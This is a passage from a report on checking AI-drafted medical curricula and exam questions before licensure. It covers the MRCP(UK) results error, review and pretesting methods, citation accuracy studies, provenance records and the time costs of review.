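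| Text | Force | What it means for AI-written material |
|---|---|---|
| Six British regulators' joint statement | Advice | Staff should communicate where and how they use AI |
| British pharmacy regulator's advice | Advice, but used in accreditation | Assessments that use AI should be valid and reliable |
| British deans' eight principles | Advice | People should oversee every use of AI |
| Requirements for the British medical knowledge test | Binding standard, backed by law | The school is responsible for the test, whoever drafts it |
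| British nursing and dental education standards | Binding standards | The ordinary requirements for courses and exams apply |
| American model nursing act and rules | Binding only where a state adopts them | The school needs an AI policy and faculty oversight |
| American nurse educators' vision statement | Advice | Schools should update curricula quickly |
| EU AI Act | Law | Drafting alone is probably not high-risk, but marking is |

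The texts that mention AI most directly tend to have the least legal force, since advice is quicker to write and easier to change than law. A regulator must therefore rely mainly on general standards to act against a dangerous AI-written module. Those standards are probably strong enough, provided the regulator learns of the problem.

### The exam that gave 283 doctors the wrong result

The Federation of the Royal Colleges of Physicians runs MRCP(UK), a set of exams that doctors take on the way to becoming specialist physicians. Candidates have already qualified as doctors, so it is not a licensing exam, but failing it can delay their careers.

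On 6 September 2023, 1,451 candidates took the Part 2 written exam. The Federation of the Royal Colleges of Physicians gave 283 of them, almost one in five, the wrong result. It told 222 candidates who had failed that they had passed, and 61 who had passed that they had failed. All 61 were international candidates, according to the Federation.

The cause was a fault in transferring exam data from the digital exam provider to the MRCP(UK) database, according to an independent review by Professor John McLachlan, which the Federation of the Royal Colleges of Physicians (2025) announced that November. The fault changed candidates' total marks and disrupted test equating, the statistical process that adjusts the pass mark so that easier and harder versions of the exam set the same standard.

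There was a warning sign at the time. The pass rate was somewhat higher than usual, particularly for graduates of British medical schools, and the Federation of the Royal Colleges of Physicians acknowledges that people questioned it. The published figures show how large the effect was:

(222 − 61) / 1,451 = 0.11

The reported pass rate was therefore about 11 percentage points too high, but the results still went out. The Federation's own audit eventually found the error, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *MRCP(UK) exam results issue*, and the Federation announced it on 19 February 2025. The British Geriatrics Society, whose specialty's trainees were among those affected, noted that the error had happened nearly 18 months earlier and stressed the harm to candidates' personal lives and careers (BGS).

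This was the second announcement of wrong MRCP(UK) results in about two years. In January 2023, MRCP(UK) (2023) reported discrepancies between the marksheets from a clinical exam and its electronic records. At most 12 of 2,500 candidates (fewer than 0.5%) got the wrong result. Staff found that error during quality checks on the same round of results.

After the General Medical Council (GMC) raised concerns about errors in postgraduate exams, the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, which represents the colleges jointly, issued guidance on quality assurance. The guidance draws on work by the colleges' exam teams and the GMC, and describes ways colleges have prevented marking errors or reduced their effects, according to the Clinical Services Journal's *GMC welcomes new guidance to strengthen quality assurance in postgraduate medical exams*. The GMC's medical director, Pushpinder Mangat, welcomed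 the guidance.

Better checks on marking would also help an exam with AI-written questions, but they would not detect errors in the answer key. If the key wrongly listed an antihistamine as the correct answer, a computer that transferred every answer and applied the key perfectly would still give marks for it.

A wrong key would also be harder to notice from the pass rate. In the earlier example with three wrong keys and 3,000 candidates, the pass rate fell by 1.5 points if most candidates had learned the correct treatment:

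(49 − 4) / 3,000 = 0.015

If most had learned the error, the pass rate rose by 0.9 points:

(36 − 9) / 3,000 = 0.009

Pass rates can easily change that much from one sitting to the next. Exam staff who released results that were 11 points too high would have little reason to stop for a one-point change.

The remedy would also be different. Once the Federation knew about the data fault, it could work out who had really passed. An exam body that found an error in its answer key could also rescore the papers and tell the candidates. But if the candidates' schools had taught them the same error, some of them would by then have spent 18 months treating patients.

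## Which checks would catch errors before licensure?

Doctors may treat patients for months before an exam body corrects an error in their results. A school can find errors earlier by checking its material at several points, from the competency framework to the student's first work with patients.

Under assumed success rates, checking the sources and using two independent reviewers would cut 50 serious errors in 1,000 exam questions to four, and pretesting would remove about half of the remaining four. All of these checks would miss an error shared by the source, the reviewers and the candidates. In the closest published example, a Swiss exam for specialists, 23 of 90 questions drafted by ChatGPT passed screening and review.

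| Check | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Sort tasks by stakes | Deciding how much checking each document needs |
| Compare the framework with practice data | Finding missing skills and wrong weights |
| Open the source behind each clinical claim | Finding invented, outdated or misread guidance |
| Answer each question before seeing the key | Finding wrong keys and second right answers |
| Use a reviewer from another institution | Finding habits that colleagues share |
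| Pretest | Finding faults that show up in candidates' answers |
| Watch students with patients or in simulation | Finding errors that students have learned |
| Record the model, prompt, sources and edits | Finding every copy of a claim that proves false |

### Sorting tasks by stakes

*Making AI Agents Practical in Health Professions Education* (Rejeleene and Mehta, 2026) offers course directors and deans a framework for using AI agents. For each task, the school writes down the educational problem, what the agent may do, the data and tools it needs, who oversees it, how to measure success and how high the stakes are. Schools begin with low-stakes pilots and expand only after evaluating safety and educational value. People make all decisions about assessment, wellness, remediation, progression and promotion. An agent could summarise a student's portfolio, for example, but a person would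 decide whether the student moves up a year.

The framework is a proposal, and none of its six examples, which range from tutoring to simulated patients, covers writing a curriculum or an exam. It is also unclear whether approving an answer key counts as a decision about assessment, though it probably should, because the key determines who gets the mark.

The checks a document needs should depend on what could happen if a student believed an error in it, not on whether it is graded. A wrong room number in a timetable would waste a few minutes. Any material that covers drugs, doses or the order of treatment needs every check in the table, because an error could injure someone. This includes ungraded practice questions. Students learn from the feedback, so a practice question that puts antihistamines first could harm patients as much as the same question in a final exam. A competency framework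 also needs every check, because the rest of the course depends on it.

Boards that certify specialists differ on whether AI may help write their exams. The American Board of Radiology forbids using generative AI to produce exam content, including images, according to ABR's *AI Presents Opportunities and Challenges for Medical Specialty Boards*. Any pilots would be in low-risk areas and under human oversight. The American Board of Obstetrics and Gynecology uses a private language model to turn its oral exam material into multiple-choice questions. ABOG's *Artificially Generated Items* (2026) explains that the correct answer comes from the guide for oral examiners. This is safer than asking a model to supply the medical knowledge, but the conversion could still drop a detail that makes the answer right.

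### Comparing the framework with practice

To find a missing skill, a school needs a list that the agent did not write. An American nursing school could match each of the 149 activities in NCSBN's survey to an outcome in its framework. A person should do the matching, not the agent, and staff would then have to add an outcome for every unmatched activity or explain why new nurses don't need that activity.

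An outside list of required topics also helps reveal gaps in exam questions. Anschuetz, Stricker and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented versus expert-authored multiple-choice questions*, asked GPT-4o to write questions for the Swiss specialist exam in gynaecology and obstetrics. They withheld the exam's blueprint from the model, which kept returning to common topics. It could not produce questions on sexual medicine and offered few adequate ones on emergencies, infections or pre-eclampsia. Because the team knew what the exam had to cover, it could see the gaps and ask for those topics by name.

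Practice data record what practitioners do, which may differ from what they should do. If few nurses teach patients to use auto-injectors because nobody trained them to, the task will appear rare in a survey. Ratings of importance, which NBME and NCSBN both ask for, partly correct for this.

### Opening the source

A clinical claim should come with a dated source, and a person should open that source. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a 2026 paper on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose.

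AI systems still cite sources that don't exist. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 350 questions based on American guidelines for bone and joint surgery. It gave 2,736 references, of which 195 (7%) were fabricated. Only 49% were correct in every detail, such as title, journal and page numbers, and 28 of the 350 answers had no faulty references. Many of these mistakes are small, but a wrong title or page number makes it harder for a reviewer to find the paper.

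A real source may still not support the claim it is cited for. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 222 questions about four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and required them to back every claim with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 supplied a quotation for 98% of its claims, but another language model judged that the quotations fully supported only 37%. The best models reached 72% to 78%. In most of the failures, the quotation partly supported the claim. For example, an agent might write in a module that adrenaline should be given before antihistamines, and quote a real line about injecting adrenaline into the outer thigh. That line is relevant but doesn't establish the order.

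When Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85%. Most of the claims were supportable, but a reader could not have known that from the original quotations.

The reviewer has to know the local rules to judge whether a source is adequate. Kim and colleagues recommend that the newest national standard take precedence when guidelines conflict, and that the exam body record the alternatives.

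The evidence for using a second model to check references is discouraging. *GhostCite* (2026) tested how well 13 models with online search could sort valid references from invalid ones, using 50 of each. Average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The most accurate model reached 56% by rejecting nearly everything, including 44 of the 50 valid references. Later models may do better, but a school should test one on references already known to be valid or invalid before relying on it.

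### Answering first, and asking an outsider

Reviewers are probably more likely to notice a wrong answer key if they answer the question before seeing it. The nearest experimental support comes from pathology, where *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that people's judgements moved towards an AI's prediction whether or not the system was accurate, and that time pressure made this worse. More experienced people relied less on the AI, which may protect them from bad suggestions but also lead them to ignore good ones. The experiment did not involve exam questions, but hiding the key until reviewers have answered takes little effort to try.

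Many schools have no independent reviewer for their exam questions. *Questioning the questions* surveyed 39 people, mostly at American medical schools, and 32 said their school reviewed its questions. When asked who checked the content, 26 of them named the person who wrote the question, which was the most common answer. Only 12 named a review committee. Review of AI-written questions can be just as thin. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated multiple-choice questions in clinical pathology*, a single expert reviewed most of the 260 AI-written questions and discarded or edited more than half of them.

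Kim and colleagues set a higher minimum for licensing exams. Two qualified experts must independently approve both the content and the answer key, with a procedure for settling disagreements. One of them should come from another institution, because people who work together may have learned the same local habits, and both should consult the current guideline instead of relying on memory. Outside review is practical even for an ordinary course. *No knowledge gap in human physiology after remote teaching* describes a medical school course in which senior students, one external assessor and two external faculty members read the exam before anyone takes it.

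### Pretesting and watching students

Pretesting can catch a wrong key that every reviewer missed, as long as enough candidates know the right answer. A Thai medical school runs a similar check after exams. *Detection of flawed multiple-choice questions in preclinical medical education* (Srisomsak, Sitticharoon and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,238 questions from six years of the school's exams. Staff flagged a question if fewer than 25% of students chose the key or if weaker students did better on it than stronger ones. They also looked for questions on which another option was as popular as the key.

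Course directors corrected 81 questions. Of the 77 with full statistics, the two numerical rules had flagged 66 (86%), and staff found the other 11 from the pattern of answers. These counts include only errors that somebody noticed, so they would exclude a question where the answer key was wrong and students made the same mistake.

A practical test can reveal such an error because an examiner sees what the student does. Suppose that 60% of a class has learned to give the antihistamine first, and an examiner watches five students treat anaphylaxis on a manikin. If students act on what they learned, the chance that at least one reaches for the wrong drug is:

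1 − 0.4⁵ = 0.99, or 99%

The chance that at least two of the five students make the error is 91%. If only one makes it, that looks like a weak student, but the same error in two or three suggests a problem with the teaching. If only 10% of the class had learned the error, the chance of seeing it in at least one of five students would be 41%.

The examiner's checklist has to come from the guideline, because a checklist based on the faulty module would give students marks for choosing the wrong drug. Practical exams cover only a few skills, so schools should use them for emergencies in which the order of treatment matters. Watching students on hospital placements covers more skills, provided supervisors report repeated mistakes as well as correcting them.

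### From 50 errors to four

To illustrate with assumed rates, suppose that 50 of 1,000 exam questions contain a serious error. A person who opens the sources finds half of the errors. Two reviewers in turn each find 60% of the errors that remain, and pretesting then flags half of the rest.

| Errors left after each check | Independent second reviewer | Second reviewer with the same blind spots |
|---|---|---|
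| None yet | 50 | 50 |
| Source check | 25 | 25 |
| First reviewer | 10 | 10 |
| Second reviewer | 4 | 7.5 |
| Pretest | 2 | 3.75 |

The last column shows the result if the second reviewer has the same blind spots as the first and so finds only 25% of the remaining errors. That reviewer is still worth having, but removes 2.5 errors instead of 6. In practice, even a very different second reviewer might find fewer than 60% of them, because the errors one expert misses tend to be hard to find.

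With fixed rates, the order of the checks doesn't change the result:

50 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 2

The order of the checks affects how many flawed questions real candidates see in pretesting, so it makes sense to remove as many errors as possible beforehand. A school can replace the assumed detection rates for its source checkers and reviewers with measured ones by running a seeded-error audit, which counts how many deliberately planted errors they catch.

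The multiplication works only if every check has some chance of finding every error. Now suppose that five of the 50 errors are ones that nobody involved can see, because the source contains them, both reviewers believe them and the candidates have learned them. The other 45 shrink as before:

(45 × 0.04) + 5 = 6.8 errors left

Adding three more reviewers who each find 60% of the visible errors would hardly help:

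(45 × 0.04 × 0.4³) + 5 = 5.1 errors left

More checks of the same kind can't remove those five errors, so the school needs a check that relies on something else. If all the reviewers believed that antihistamines came first, someone who checked the current guideline could still find the mistake. If the guideline itself were wrong, the error would probably last until new research or harm to patients exposed it.

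### A record that can find the claim again

Some errors will get through, and guidance that was right when a school used it will later change. The school then needs to find every lecture, question and simulation that repeats the claim. A record for the anaphylaxis module might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Adrenaline is the first drug for anaphylaxis |
| Source | Title, edition, date and section of the national guideline |
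| Opened by | Name of the clinician, and the date |
| Drafted by | Model and version, with the prompt and the original output |
| Edits | Who changed what, and why |
| Used in | Lecture 3, practice questions 12 and 40, the 2027 final exam and two partner schools |

If the guideline changes, the school can search for it to find all of these documents, withdraw them, and contact the students who used them. The last row is the easiest to neglect. An agent that writes a new quiz from lecture 3 must add the quiz to the record, or the search will miss it and the old claim will stay in use.

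Kim and colleagues want a similar trail for every exam question. Published studies suggest that keeping one takes planning. Anschuetz and colleagues used ChatGPT through its website, where they could not control or archive the model's settings. Their review process also did not allow them to record every revision, so they could not tell how much the editing had changed the questions' difficulty. The school should save the output as well as the prompt, because the same prompt can produce a different answer the next day.

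### Programmes that have published results

The Swiss specialist exam is the best available test of several checks in sequence. It is a high-stakes national exam, but not a licensing exam, because the candidates are already doctors. An initial screening removed half of the AI drafts. A national board of about 15 experts then judged the remaining questions alongside new ones by human experts, without knowing which were AI-written.

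| Stage | Drafted with GPT-4o | Written by experts |
|---|---|---|
| First drafts | 90 | 25 |
| Sent to the review board | 45 | 23 |
| Approved | 23 | 15 |
| Used in the exam | 12 | 14 |

The screeners approved 26% of the AI drafts, compared with 60% of the experts' questions. They mostly rejected AI drafts for being too simple or badly built. They rejected 12 for factual errors, irrelevant content or unclear cases.

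The exam had 304 candidates, and the 12 AI questions distinguished stronger from weaker candidates about as well as the other questions did. The AI questions were easier. Candidates answered 85% of them correctly, compared with 74% of the experts' new questions. In six of the 11 AI questions with a single best answer, each wrong option was chosen by fewer than 5% of the candidates near the end of their training. The checks produced usable questions but did not fix a common weakness of AI drafts. The committee had also picked what it considered the best questions, so the results may overstate how well the method works.

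After the exam, the organisers dropped five questions for factual or formal reasons. All five were older, human-written questions that had already been through review and an earlier exam. The organisers didn't drop any of the new questions from either source.

Switzerland's licensing exam for doctors has a longer record, but people write its questions. *Essential steps in the development, implementation, evaluation and quality assurance* (Schurter, Escher and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 60 experts draft questions at a two-day workshop. Members of all five participating medical faculties take part in every round of revision, and the editors recheck any question that is five years old. When the organisers find a flawed question after the written exam, they tell its author and the review board. Candidates also sit a separate practical exam with actors trained to play patients.

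About 40 of the 300 questions (13%) had to be excluded from the first exam, in 2011, compared with about 15 (5%) from the eleventh. Feedback to the question writers probably helped, but the process changed in several ways over the decade, so the report can't show which change mattered most. The question writers also teach at the faculties whose students take the exam, so shared errors are possible.

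The American Board of Emergency Medicine has published results for a narrower check, which looked for questions on which candidates from different groups performed differently. *Beyond the Score* (2026) reports that over eight years the statistics flagged 597 of 3,736 questions (16%), which then went to an expert panel. All of these programmes count what their checks caught, but to learn how many serious errors got past, they would have to plant errors and count how many the checks missed.

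### Does checking use up the time saved?

The Hong Kong emergency medicine study, *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education*, logged the working time for 100 questions of each kind:

| Person-hours | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and prompts | 2.5 | 2 |
| Writing | 2 | 71 |
| Review | 15 | 17 |
| Corrections and editing | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 24.5 | 96 |

Nearly all of the saving came from writing. Review took about as long for both, and it made up 61% of the total for the AI questions. The school could spend some of the saving on better checks:

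(96 − 24.5) × 60 / 100 = 43 minutes saved per question

Even if a clinician needed 15 minutes to open the sources and an outside reviewer needed another 10, the AI question would take 18 minutes less than the human one. *A scoping review of the use of generative artificial intelligence tools* gives another favourable example, in which AI cut the work on a set of clinical scenarios from 1,190 person-minutes to 576 and the cost from £1,530 to £652.

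The American Board of Family Medicine had worse results when it used GPT-4o to write 25 variations on existing questions over nine months (Wang, Price and colleagues, 2026, *Lessons Learned in Evaluating Generative Artifical Intelligence (AI) for Clone Item Development*). The board could eventually use 23, but all of them needed extensive editing. Twenty-two had invented or inaccessible references, 18 had clinically implausible patient cases, and 16 had explanations that lacked necessary detail. The board concluded that reviewing the questions took more effort than the drafting saved.

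The standard of checking may explain part of the difference. The board's reviewers examined references and explanations as well as questions, and many of the faults were in the references and explanations. A school that skips these checks will save more time, but partly because it will find fewer errors. The nine months also included eight rounds of work on the prompts, which would have taken less time per question in a larger batch.

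### People make mistakes too, but more slowly

A ban on AI drafting would not remove the need for these checks. In Hong Kong, reviewers found factual errors in four of the 100 human-written questions and six of the AI-written ones. At the Thai school, about 33 of the 81 corrected questions had the wrong answer key. People probably wrote nearly all of those questions, since the exams date from 2017 to 2022. Aydin and colleagues note that flaws persist in faculty-written questions despite well-known guidelines, partly because the effects of training fade.

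AI can also check material that nobody has time to read. Old questions on the Swiss licensing exam are reviewed after five years. Software could search a whole collection on the day a guideline changes and list the questions that might conflict with it. The five models in Bedi and colleagues' study flagged most of the questions that physicians had faulted. False alarms would take up some of the reviewers' time, but missed errors would leave the school no worse off than before, provided the reviewers keep checking as carefully as they did without the software.

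The danger is that cheap drafting produces more than people can check. At the Hong Kong rates, the 96 hours that people needed for 100 questions would be enough for 392 AI questions. Those would need 59 hours of review instead of 17, and at a 6% error rate they would start with about 24 factual errors instead of four. If the reviewers still had only 17 hours, their time per question would fall from about ten minutes to:

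17 × 60 / 392 = 2.6 minutes

Reviewers may also get worse at the job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) draws on decades of automation research to argue that supervising AI agents can itself weaken a person's ability to supervise them. The paper discusses agents in general and does not test exam reviewers, but a clinician who approves drafts all day and no longer writes questions could plausibly lose some of the skill needed to judge those drafts.

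Recruiting more reviewers is hard, and few schools could match the 635 volunteers who serve on NBME's committees. Schools can instead limit the number of questions to what their reviewers have time to check. The Swiss specialist exam's committee set a similar limit, allowing at most 12 AI questions in the first year although the board had approved 23. A school with 60 hours of reviewing time and a standard of 30 minutes per question can approve at most 120 questions, however many its agent drafts.
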